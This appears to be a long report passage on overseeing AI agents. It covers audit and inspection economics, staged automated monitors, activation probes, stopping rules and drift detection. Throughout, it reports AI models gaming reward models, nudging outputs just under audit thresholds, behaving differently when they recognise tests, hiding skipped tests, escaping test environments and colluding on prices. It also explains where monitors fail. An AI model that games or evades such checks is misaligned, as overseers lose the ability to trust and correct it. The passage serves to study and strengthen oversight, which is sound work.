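If neither breakthroughs nor breakdowns matter and inspections are perfect, fixed and random inspection dates do equally well. Evidence of shirking never disappears in this setting, whereas the firm's neglect can go unnoticed by its regulator if quality recovers before the next visit.

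AI agents are often closer to that second case because they leave logs. A reviewer who works only on Fridays can open any action from the whole week, so an agent would gain nothing by behaving well only on Fridays. The agent must not be able to predict which actions the reviewer will open. Reviewing logs this way works only if the log is complete and the fault is visible in it, and the reviewer still won't find a fault that began on Monday until Friday at the earliest.

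### Rare bad news that ends the relationship

In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2022) models a principal who chooses both when to monitor an employee and what kind of signal to buy. The employee receives a fixed wage and privately decides whether to work. The principal can buy any signal about the employee's effort that doesn't reveal it with certainty, and pays more for more informative signals.

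If the principal wants the employee to work at all times, the best signal is a rare piece of bad news that is more likely when the employee shirks and that leads to immediate dismissal. Nothing else the principal could have learned affects the job. The longer the employee stays, the rarer and more precise the bad news becomes, and this happens so quickly that some employees are never dismissed.

A principal may have two reasons to say nothing to an employee until it dismisses them. It could pool many weak signals into a strong one and act once, and it would avoid giving feedback that helps the employee to shirk. Someone who knows that their record is currently excellent may decide that this is a good week to relax. Monitoring can also become rarer over time because a long-serving employee has more to lose. If the job is worth $10,000 to the employee and shirking saves $50 worth of effort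 a week, shirking has to raise the weekly chance of dismissal by 0.5 percentage points to deter it. Once the job is worth $20,000, 0.25 points is enough.

This partly supports alarm-triggered monitoring. A principal that follows Wong ignores weak evidence, sets a high threshold and acts decisively when the alarm sounds. But that principal also designed the alarm and chose its error rates. A company that relies on customer complaints or on someone else's monitor has much less control. Nor can any amount of spending produce a precise signal of a fault that nobody has thought of.

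The alarm also has a different purpose in Wong's main case, where it provides incentives but no information. The employee always works, so anyone dismissed has done nothing wrong. The principal dismisses them anyway because an employee who expected mercy would shirk. A principal who instead wants to find and fix an AI agent's faults should investigate an alarm before acting on it.

### Inspections that keep reports honest

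Agents that reported their own failures would save a lot of attention, but the principal might then stop checking. By 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration was letting Boeing certify nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation largely blamed the agency's insufficient oversight.

Achim and Knoepfle work out how inspections can make self-reports truthful. In their model, the agent always knows whether it is complying with the rules, and it reports its compliance status to the principal. The principal can verify the report only through a costly inspection and can impose fines up to a limit.

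While the agent reports that it complies, it pays nothing and the principal inspects at fixed intervals. If an inspection exposed a false report, the agent would pay the largest possible fine. If the agent reports a breach, it pays a one-off fine and then a steady charge until it complies again, and the principal does not inspect during that time. The one-off fine is lower for early disclosure, because otherwise an agent might hide a breach and hope to comply again before the next inspection.

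Since the agent tells the truth, the principal knows in advance what each inspection will find. It inspects anyway, because if the agent noticed a missed inspection, it would conclude that the principal had stopped checking, and it would stop making an effort. The dates are fixed so that the agent can tell when the principal skips an inspection, which it could not do if the dates were random.

A principal that could commit to random inspections would spend less on them. Achim and Knoepfle suggest doing this by separating the people who plan inspections from those who carry them out, or by choosing inspections through sampling and keeping publicly verifiable records. The saving is largest when compliance changes quickly. As past effort matters less to present compliance, the cost of fixed inspections grows without limit while the cost of random ones falls.

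Software can help keep part of this commitment. A program can draw a random sample of an AI agent's reports every day and record whether anyone reviewed them, though it cannot make a busy reviewer read carefully. The smaller penalty for early disclosure may be even more useful. If developers score a model just as badly for admitting that it skipped a test as for hiding the fact, and don't always catch it when it hides this, they are training it to hide skipped tests.

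### How large the penalty must be

These models share a simple piece of arithmetic. An agent that weighs gains against losses will avoid a deviation if:

*g* ≤ (*d* − *h*) × *P*

Here *g* is what the agent gains by deviating, *d* is the chance that the principal penalises the agent if it deviates, *h* is the chance that the principal mistakenly penalises it if it behaves, and *P* is how much the agent loses from a penalty.

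Suppose the agent gains 10 points by deviating. A random audit of 2% of actions, by a reviewer who makes no mistakes, deters it only if the penalty is at least 500 points. If an alarm flags 40% of bad actions and 1% of harmless ones, and every flag brings a penalty, about 26 points is enough. But if the alarm flags this kind of deviation no more often than it flags harmless actions, no penalty is large enough.

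Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, a mathematical paper on comparing monitoring systems, applies a version of this condition to an AI agent. The principal reviews tasks in blocks of *n* and restricts the agent's access if a particular signal appears in any of them. For a deviation that produces the signal in 40% of tasks, the condition is:

*g* ≤ *δ*^*n* × (1 − 0.6^*n*) × *P*

Each extra task in a block makes detection more likely but delays the penalty, and *δ* measures how much the agent discounts each period of delay. If *δ* is 0.9, reviewing one task at a time deters gains of up to 36% of the penalty. Reviewing blocks of three raises that to 57%, but blocks of five deter gains of only up to 54%, so enlarging the blocks eventually weakens deterrence.

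Liu's condition leaves out *h*, which matters a great deal in this example. Honest work produces each of the two possible signals half the time, and each of the two kinds of deviation makes one of them rarer. Whichever signal leads to the restriction, an agent could lower its risk by choosing the deviation that makes that signal rarer. Even with a high detection rate, the principal needs a signal that appears more often with misconduct than with honest work.

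Detection also does little to deter violations if nobody acts on it. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that uses AI to find violations by firms. They conclude that a partial investment in monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence, especially when people must review what the AI flags. In the example above, if the alarm flagged twice as many actions as people could review and they chose which to review at random, the penalty would have to double to about 51 points. Jin and colleagues find that the false-positive rate can then matter as much as how intensively the regulator monitors.

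Theorists know less about imperfect checks than about perfect ones. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies but leaves noisy or partial verification for future work. Most checks of an AI agent's work are noisy or partial.

### What an AI agent has to lose

The harder problem is *P*. An employee who loses a job loses income, but an AI agent has no wages, and it is not clear that closing one session and starting another does anything to the agent that it would have worked to avoid.

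Su (2026) argues in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that an incentive can change an agent's behaviour only by changing what the agent can do, what it gets or what it believes. A bonus the agent cannot spend does none of these. The threat of losing future rewards can work only on an agent that persists between tasks, for example by keeping its memory, account and permissions from week to week. Under this theory, an agent that starts afresh each time responds only to what happens within the task.

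Su ran 240 trials with two models on 60 tasks. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. This suggests that a principal should not expect much from telling agents that careless ones will be replaced, although 240 trials could easily miss a small effect. A policy that allocated computing resources by task raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost, probably because extra computing helps with hard tasks rather than because the models were working for a reward.

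Training is a more plausible source of penalties. Developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If an audit lowers the score of a bad output, it acts as a fine, whether or not the model fears anything. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" in this sense, to mean a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely.

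Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested audits of this kind in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained a small language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people would like each response. Reward models make mistakes, and training tends to exploit those mistakes. They audited each response with some probability, replacing its score with one from two stronger reward models and subtracting a fine if the original score was much too high.

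In the classic economic theory of deterrence, a 2% chance of a fine of 50 deters as well as a 20% chance of a fine of 5, since the expected fine is the same. In this experiment, rare severe audits deterred less than frequent mild ones. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before this training 66.6% of the time with no audits, 67.2% with rare severe audits and 71.4% with frequent mild ones.

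Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to how rare, very large fines affect training. A few examples dominate the updates to the model, so it learns less from the rest. More audits also put more accurate scores into training, which could improve the model without any deterrence. The researchers checked this by auditing 5% of responses without fines, and the preference rate rose only to 68.0%. They did not repeat the check at 20%, so accurate scores may explain some of the advantage there. The audits covered only one pairing of model and reward model, each with about 2 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

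### When the auditor also responds

An automated auditor can also be in training, which gives it incentives of its own. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a solver that may misbehave and an auditor that decides whether to check. The solver behaves if its gain from misbehaving is less than the audit probability times the difference between its reward and its penalty. The auditor gains reward for each violation it catches and loses some for each check, so it has little incentive to check a solver that nearly always behaves.

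The two settle, if they settle at all, where neither gains by changing. Leaving out penalties for false alarms, the rates there are:

audit rate = gain from misbehaving ÷ (reward − penalty)

misbehaviour rate = cost of a check ÷ reward for a catch

Suppose the solver gains 1 point by misbehaving, the gap between reward and penalty is 10 points, and the auditor loses 1 point for each check and gains 20 for each catch. The auditor checks 10% of the work and the solver misbehaves 5% of the time. If the designer doubles the gap to 20 points by making the penalty harsher, the auditor checks only 5% of the work, but the solver still misbehaves 5% of the time. To reduce misbehaviour, the designer has to reduce the auditor's loss per check or increase its gain per catch.

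A principal that fixes the audit rate in advance avoids this problem, because nobody needs a separate reason for each check. The same ability to commit let random inspections use fewer resources in Achim and Knoepfle's work.

Agarwal and colleagues found that this balance is generally unstable, so they tried changing the rewards during training. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the solver, wrote programs or declined to answer, while another copy wrote tests to expose bugs. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards based on recent results. The share of problems for which the solver wrote a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards, it stayed around 60%. On a separate set of programming problems, the share was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% under a simple fixed reward, but the solver declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems overall. The experiment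 used one training run per method. Changing the rewards can substantially change a model's behaviour, but some of the change may be because the solver became more cautious rather than more competent.

### Behaving well only when a check seems likely

Training used as a penalty can also teach evasion, because a model learns whatever scores well with its checker. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, neither of two reward models could verify facts. Models trained against one, which rewarded confident detail, invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in at least 97% of test questions. Models trained against the other, which rewarded a show of diligence, learned to avoid answering and left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the model.

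An agent may also learn to predict checks and behave well only when it expects one. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends auditing random samples in addition to the audits that alarms trigger.

A first hint that models can learn to avoid audits comes from a set of training runs in which Wang and colleagues audited every response whose scores from two reward models differed by more than a fixed amount. Responses just below that threshold were 3.7% more common than a smooth curve would predict. With random audits, which have no threshold to stay under, the excess was 0.1%. The difference could still be chance, and the share of responses over the threshold rose during training from 5% to about 8%, so the model was not avoiding these audits to any large extent. The threshold audits also improved the model about as much per audit as random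 ones did, so the main argument for random audits here is that they are harder to learn to avoid.

Different models may respond to oversight in different ways. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had AI models set prices in a simulated market with two sellers, where models tend to drift towards prices above the competitive level. They compared logging the prices, asking for one revision and vetoing prices. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, a request for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it, and GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above it under all three kinds of oversight. These are not the strongest models of late 2026, but their responses differed enough that it is risky to assume one model of inspection describes every AI agent. A principal can measure an agent's response by giving it matched tasks, some with a notice that a reviewer will read the log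 and some without.

### An agent with no wish to shirk

Hadfield and Koh suggest that designers might leave an AI agent no temptation to shirk. In the model by Varas and colleagues, the threshold *q* falls if the agent values good work for its own sake, and if it cares enough, the condition for full effort holds with no inspections at all. Inspections are then no longer needed as an incentive, but the regulator may still want to know about quality, which changes over time even at full effort. Similarly, an entirely loyal AI agent can misread or lose track of an instruction, and the principal would still need to find out. Scheduled reviews would suit such an agent well.

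Designers cannot be sure that an agent has only the goals they intended. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model later suggested that a user who had trouble with their spouse hire an assassin, although nobody had asked for that goal. Hadfield and Koh also note that AI agents might cheat in ways people cannot detect, and that other AI agents may be better at catching them.

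Testing can provide some reassurance if an agent behaves the same way in a test as at work. Hadfield and Koh wrote in 2025 that AI agents would not be able to distinguish the laboratory from the real world for the foreseeable future. That prediction now looks too confident, given that OpenAI found some models behaved better in production than in tests. A principal cannot count on the difference always going that way.

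A principal who does not know whether an agent is loyal can compare the harm from two possible mistakes. Reviewing a loyal agent's actions at random, when a schedule would have been enough, wastes some reviews on moments when there is little to learn. Relying on predictable checks could leave the principal with a clean record and no idea what the agent does the rest of the time, if the agent has learned to recognise those checks. The second mistake is probably worse unless inspections take a great deal of reviewers' time, which favours making at least some reviews unpredictable to the agent.

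## How automated alarms are built and tuned

No matter when a principal inspects its agents' work, people will not see most of it. Automated monitors can check every action, but the most accurate ones are too slow and expensive to run that often. Designers therefore often arrange monitors in stages. Each stage settles the easy cases and passes the doubtful ones to a slower, more expensive and usually more accurate check.

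### Following one action through four stages

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent writes a short program and tries to run it with the command `python cleanup.py`. The program might delete temporary files or the customer database.

When an agent tries to run a script such as `cleanup.py`, the monitoring system first applies fixed rules that compare the command with lists of what the agent may and may not do. These rules can allow a command that only lists files and block one that deletes a production database by name, but they can't determine what `cleanup.py` does. The command therefore goes to a classifier that uses little compute and calculates a score from the model's internal signals. In this example, the score is too high to ignore but too low to be conclusive.

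Next, a language-model monitor reads the company's request, the command and the program. It detects that the program would delete a backup folder that nobody mentioned, and outputs a verdict with a short reason. Finally, a person reads the reason and the relevant part of the log, and decides what to do.

The table gives invented figures for a day with 10,000 actions, ten of them bad.

| Stage | What it reads | What it outputs | Cost per action | Actions it receives | Bad actions among them |
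|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The command | Allow, block or pass on | Almost nothing | 10,000 | 10 |
| Cheap classifier | The model's internal signals | A score | Almost nothing | 3,000 | 9 |
| Language-model monitor | The request, the action and related files | A verdict and a reason | $0.01 | 300 | 7 |
| Human reviewer | The reason and part of the log | A decision | $1 | 50 | 5 |

The language model costs $3 a day and the reviewer costs $50. Running the language model on every action would cost $100, and having people check every action would cost $10,000.

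The savings come with missed bad actions, which add up from stage to stage. In this example, even a perfect language model and a perfect reviewer could find only seven of the ten bad actions, because the two cheapest stages had already missed three. Early stages should send anything doubtful to the next stage, because a false alarm from the classifier costs a cent of computing, while a bad action it misses may never reach a person.

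Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, uses a shorter sequence of checks, which Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Lists of permitted commands and a sandbox, an isolated area where a program can do little damage, cover many actions. A small language model reviews the others before they run, and it can open files to see what a script does. When the model blocks an action, it sends its reason to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue without involving the user.

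This classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and interrupts about 7% of chats at least once. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, though a share of actions can't be compared directly with a share of chats. These figures are good evidence that the classifier saves attention but weak evidence that it is safe, because Gomes and McPeak do not say how many risky actions it lets through.

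Cursor needed examples of both harmless and risky actions to test the classifier. It collected about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, removed duplicates and labelled 6,122 actions. The worst cases were too rare in that data, so the team invented some, such as an agent reading secrets or touching production data. Whenever the team changed its policy on what counted as risky, it had to update the labels. It also ran the classifier on the same cases repeatedly. If the results were inconsistent, such as an action being allowed six times and blocked four times, the written policy was usually too vague.

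Some alarms can block an activity before a person reviews it. Anthropic revealed in July 2026 that its models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. It then announced a system that detects when a model tries to escape a test or obtains internet access, immediately blocks the activity and alerts the people in charge, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Blocking first makes sense here because a false alarm only interrupts a test.

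### Choosing the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad actions but also flags more harmless ones.

Suppose the score is an accurate probability *p* that an action is bad. As in the earlier cost model, *a* is the cost of a review, *w* is the disruption from a false alarm and *L* is the loss from an undetected failure. Flagging the action costs *a* + (1 − *p*)*w* on average, and ignoring it costs *pL*. If reviewers always recognise a bad action and can prevent the loss, flagging is worthwhile when:

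*p* > (*a* + *w*) ÷ (*L* + *w*)

If a review costs $1, a false alarm causes $2 of disruption and a failure costs $500, the principal should flag anything with more than a 0.6% chance of being bad. If a failure costs only $20, the threshold rises to about 14%. One monitor may therefore need different thresholds for a production database and a folder of drafts. Cursor similarly gave its classifier a rule to be more lenient when the stakes are low and more cautious when they are high.

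This formula does not account for how many reviews the principal has time to do. The next table shows four possible thresholds for an alarm on the same 10,000 actions, again with invented error rates.

| Threshold | Bad actions flagged | All flags | Extra reviews per extra bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 2.5 | 32 | 13 |
| High | 4 | 104 | 48 |
| Medium | 5 | 195 | 91 |
| Low | 7 | 507 | 156 |

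If reviews cost $1, false alarms cause no disruption and a failure costs $500, the low threshold is best, because each additional bad action it catches takes 156 more reviews, which cost less than a failure. But a principal with only 200 reviews a day has to use the medium threshold. If a failure costs $60, the principal should use the high threshold and spend the spare reviews on something else, such as a random audit.

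In the table, moving from the medium threshold to the low one adds 312 reviews and prevents two $500 failures, so the extra reviews are worth paying for if each costs less than about $3.20.

A principal that reviews yesterday's log can rank the actions by score and read the top 200. An alarm that has to act immediately can't wait for the ranking, so its designer has to set a threshold from past scores, for example at the level that only 2% of last month's actions exceeded. If the agents start doing a different kind of work, that threshold may produce far more or far fewer flags.

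*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that detect when users ask Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind chose the classifiers' thresholds to minimise a weighted average of error rates. In that average, a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests counts ten times as much as a percentage point of missed attacks, and 25 times as much as a percentage point of false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks.

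The weights apply to rates, and ordinary requests are far more common than attacks, so the larger weight on false alarms doesn't mean Google considers one false alarm worse than one missed attack. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, 1% of ordinary requests would be 999 times as many as 1% of attacks. A weight of ten on the false alarm rate would then mean that one missed attack matters about 100 times as much as one false alarm.

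A classifier in the middle of a staged alarm needs two thresholds. It passes everything below the lower one, flags everything above the upper one and sends the rest to the next stage. A wider gap between the thresholds means more work for the next stage.

### Activation probes

When a language model processes text, it turns each token, a word or part of a word, into long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the text has some property. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages them over the *n* tokens in the text:

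score = *σ*((1 ÷ *n*) × Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ + *b*)

Here *x*ⱼ is the list of activations for token *j*, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and *σ* converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples, adjusting *w* and *b* until its scores match the labels. An attention probe also learns which tokens to count more heavily.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could lead to significant harm. The probes used activations from one of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

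All of their original training data was synthetic. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generated high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote messages to fit them in different tones, lengths and languages. In an early version, certain words revealed whether the stakes were high or low, so the researchers removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could identify from those words, along with ambiguous cases.

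The researchers then tested the probes on about 6,500 examples from six outside datasets, which included medical records, doctor-patient conversations, and requests that involved using tools. GPT-4o labelled these examples too, and the researchers checked some of the labels by hand. The probes may therefore have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, although people agreed with its labels about as well as they agreed with each other.

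The probes needed about a millionth of the computation of the language-model monitors they were compared with, because they use activations the monitored model has already produced. An attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs roughly 16,000 multiplications per token, while running a second model of that size needs about 70 billion.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models they tested could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Half of the test examples were high-stakes, so a larger share of alarms would probably be false in ordinary traffic.

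The probes were much better at ranking. Given one high-stakes and one low-stakes example, they gave the high-stakes one the higher score more than 91% of the time on average. They also caught a much larger share of high-stakes cases at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%. That many false alarms would overwhelm a human reviewer but may be acceptable when the next stage is a language model.

McKenzie and colleagues combined a probe with a language model monitor. They sent the language model the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. For most monitors, the combination did better than either part alone. One fine-tuned monitor with 8 billion parameters performed as well when it read only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain as when it read all of them. The combination did not improve on the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but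 it came close to that monitor's performance with a fraction of the compute.

Looking for uncertain cases near the median makes sense when half of the examples are high-stakes. If only one action in 1,000 is bad, the median action is clearly harmless, so a designer should escalate the cases near the alarm threshold instead.

The probes also made some simple mistakes. One rated a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but changed its rating when the researchers removed the word "emergency". The probes improved when the researchers added as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted monitor.

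This probe flags high-stakes conversations, which can help a principal decide where a failure would matter most, but it doesn't detect failures. A question about a drug dose is high-stakes even if the model answers it correctly, and an agent may lie about having run a test in a conversation that looks trivial.

Later work at Google is closer to a working alarm. On short requests, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of attacks, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a monitor, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests, while Flash flagged 0.3%. When another model had disguised the attacks, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Using the probe first and Flash only for uncertain cases gave a slightly lower overall error than Flash alone, though the error bars overlap, and cost about a fiftieth as much. Google has since put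 probes of this kind into production.

These probes look for harmful requests from users, so their error rates are weak evidence of how well a probe would detect an agent that misbehaves on a harmless request. The OpenAI classifiers described earlier do look for misbehaviour by the model. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

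### Why long records confuse monitors

Agents produce long records, and a monitor that works on short conversations may fail on long ones. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short inputs, then tested them on inputs often close to a million tokens long. A simple averaging probe missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. A few suspicious sentences that would raise the average of a short message barely change the average of a million tokens.

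Using only the highest-scoring tokens solves that problem but causes more false alarms on long inputs, because every additional token is another chance for one. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless inputs. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs. Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

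Language-model monitors have trouble with long records too. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested seven Claude models as monitors of an agent that reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. They varied the length of the records by adding irrelevant searches, with the longest exceeding 50,000 tokens. They also made matched pairs of records that differed only in whether the agent broke a rule, for example by paying the wrong person or using money reserved for something else.

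Each monitor read a whole record and rated its suspicion from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues defined the suspicion gap as the average rating of harmful records minus the average rating of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to almost nothing in the longest records. In records of more than 30,000 tokens, monitors could rate the harmless versions more suspicious than the harmful ones.

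Changing the threshold cannot repair such a monitor, because its flags are no better than a random choice of records and may be worse.

Yang and colleagues' remedy splits the work between two models. One reads the whole record and writes a ledger, a short structured list of relevant facts such as whom the user asked to pay and whom the agent paid. The other reads only the ledger and rates how suspicious the agent's behavior is. On the longest records, this widened the gap from about zero to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation.

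When the agent had broken a payment limit across several transfers, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge the record every time if it was up to 40,000 tokens long, and at least 80% of the time if it was longer. It apparently took the question as a request for help with money laundering. The ledger avoided these unexpected refusals because it used a neutral request to extract facts. But the neutral wording sometimes made the pattern look less serious than it was, so the second model gave it too low a rating.

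The comparison probably overstates the ledger's benefit. Yang and colleagues wrote separate extraction instructions for each of the four kinds of violation, but told the ordinary monitor only to look for concerning behaviour. Some of the improvement may come from telling the monitor what to look for, which a principal can do only for faults it has thought of. The weakest model gained little from the ledger on the harder kinds of violation, and stronger monitors than any of the seven are now available.

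### Deciding when to stop a run

A monitor can also score every step while the agent is working, so that the principal can stop a failing run early. But each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each step in a run that is going well has an independent 2% chance of triggering the alarm, a run of 50 steps has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, offer a way to limit the false-alarm rate for the whole run, however long it is. They start with a verifier, a model that scores each step by how well the run seems to be going. Their method leaves the verifier unchanged and uses only its scores. After each step *t*, it calculates how much better those scores fit a failing run than a successful one:

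*M*ₜ = probability of the scores so far in a failing run ÷ probability of the same scores in a successful run

*M* starts at 1. If a low score is twice as likely in a failing run as in a normal one, and the scores are independent, five low scores in a row raise *M* to 32. High scores lower it.

Ville's inequality then gives a stopping rule. In a run that will succeed, the chance that *M* ever reaches 1 ÷ *α* is at most *α*, so a principal who stops runs when *M* reaches 20 will stop at most 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. Similarly, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because the gambler's average wealth stays at $1.

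In practice nobody knows the exact probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate them from past runs with known outcomes. Because the estimates contain errors, a threshold of 20 no longer guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5%, so they choose the threshold using a separate set of past runs. They record the highest value *M* reached in each successful run, then set the threshold high enough that few successful runs would cross it, with a margin for sampling error.

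This takes a minimum number *n* of successful runs:

*n* ≥ ln *δ* ÷ ln(1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the false-alarm rate that the threshold allows, and *δ* is the chance that the true rate exceeds *α* because the sample was unlucky. Sadhuka and colleagues set *α* to 90% of the total false-alarm allowance and *δ* to the other 10%. A total allowance of 5% then requires at least 116 successful runs, and an allowance of 1% requires at least 765. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm.

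E-valuator was tested on six sets of questions and maths problems. On one set, where each question requires combining several facts, the limit on false alarms was 40% of successful runs. E-valuator stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's scores directly stopped 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones. On a set of maths problems, stopping runs early saved 16% of the tokens but reduced the share of correct answers from 57% to 49%, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

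Those false-alarm rates are reasonable for saving compute but far too high if a person must review each alarm. The method limits false alarms but not misses, so a weak verifier with a strict limit would catch very little. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble past ones, so a new model or a new kind of task would require fresh data. Sadhuka and colleagues tested the detection of wrong answers and mention unsafe behaviour only as a possible later use. A principal who wanted to detect misbehaviour this way would need records of misbehaving runs to estimate *M*.

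### Turning internal activity into text

Someone has to decide in advance what a probe should look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended tool developed by Anthropic. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both models together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, which rewards descriptions that contain useful information about the activation.

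The researchers used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being evaluated but had not said so. This could help a principal who worries that an agent behaves well only when it expects a check. However, the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true explanations, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

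Monitors that read only text may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved from trying to explain neural networks fully to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

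An agent's record also contains too many activations for people to read a description of each one, so a language model would have to read most of the descriptions. The principal would still need a threshold to decide which descriptions reach a person.

### When a monitor shares the agent's faults

If an agent wrongly treats a command as safe, a monitor built on the same model may well make the same error. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems' blind spots are correlated. They make an economic argument and don't measure how much the blind spots overlap.

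If two monitors each miss 30% of bad actions and their errors are independent, only 9% of bad actions get past both. A third independent monitor with the same miss rate would reduce this to 2.7%. Even a modest overlap in the monitors' errors can raise these figures substantially.

Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot that covers 15% of bad actions. Two monitors together then miss about 18%, and three miss about 15.5%. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot cannot bring the miss rate below 15%.

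Adding monitors also causes more false alarms if any one of them can send an action to a person. If each flags 1% of harmless actions independently, two monitors flag about 199 of the 9,990 harmless actions in the earlier example, which almost uses up the 200 reviews. Three flag nearly 300. A principal can avoid this by averaging the monitors' scores or raising their thresholds, but then a bad action that only one monitor detects may go unflagged.

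Combining monitors helps most when they make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues improved a probe by combining it with a less accurate language model, which suggests that the two were wrong about different cases. The two monitors differed in size, and the probe used activations while the language model read text. Buying a monitor from another company may help less than expected, because companies train their models on much of the same public text.

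No combination of monitors can detect a fault that leaves no trace in anything they read. If the principal never wrote down that certain customers must not receive emails, every monitor may approve an email to one of them, even if the monitors come from different companies. Agreement between monitors is weak evidence that an action is correct when they may all miss the same fault.

A principal can measure the overlap only on failures it found another way, such as through a random audit. Suppose an audit has found 20 failures and each of two monitors missed eight of them. If their errors were independent, both monitors would have missed about three of the same failures. If they both missed the same seven, the second monitor adds little. The audit of 200 actions a day in the earlier example finds one failure every five days, so collecting 20 would take about 100 days.

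## Detecting gradual drift

Most of the monitors described so far judge one action or record at a time, but an agent's behaviour can change substantially without any single action looking wrong. Marín and Chaudhary (2026) point out in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* that one transfer of $4,800 is normal, while five in a row to the same destination look like an attempt to stay under a reporting limit. A rule that checks each transfer separately will pass all five.

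Drift may not be visible in any single task. An agent that used to skip a required check in one task out of 100 might start skipping it in five. Each skipped check looks like the earlier ones, and only the rate has changed. To notice the change, the principal has to compare the agent's recent behaviour with a record of how it behaved when the principal approved it.

### Permitted steps, different pattern

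A rule that checks actions one at a time gives the same output for every sequence of permitted actions. In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) uses this to prove that nobody can tell from the rule's output alone whether the agent still behaves as approved. Fernandez thinks every practical enforcement system has this limitation. That is probably too strong, because a daily spending cap, for example, adds up past actions. But a cap covers only a total that somebody thought to limit.

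The table compares two stretches of 50 actions from one of Fernandez's simulations.

| Type of action | First 50 actions | Last 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe reads and queries | 72% | 26% |
| Moderately risky writes and sends | 20% | 70% |
| Risky actions | 8% | 4% |
| Rule violations | 0 | 0 |

Fernandez's remedy is to store a summary of the agent's first 50 actions and never update it. The summary records how often the agent used each tool and how deep its delegation went, meaning how many times a task passed from one agent to another. A deviation score then compares later behaviour with the summary:

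deviation = 0.40 × change in tool use + 0.35 × average risk of the tools used + 0.25 × change in delegation depth

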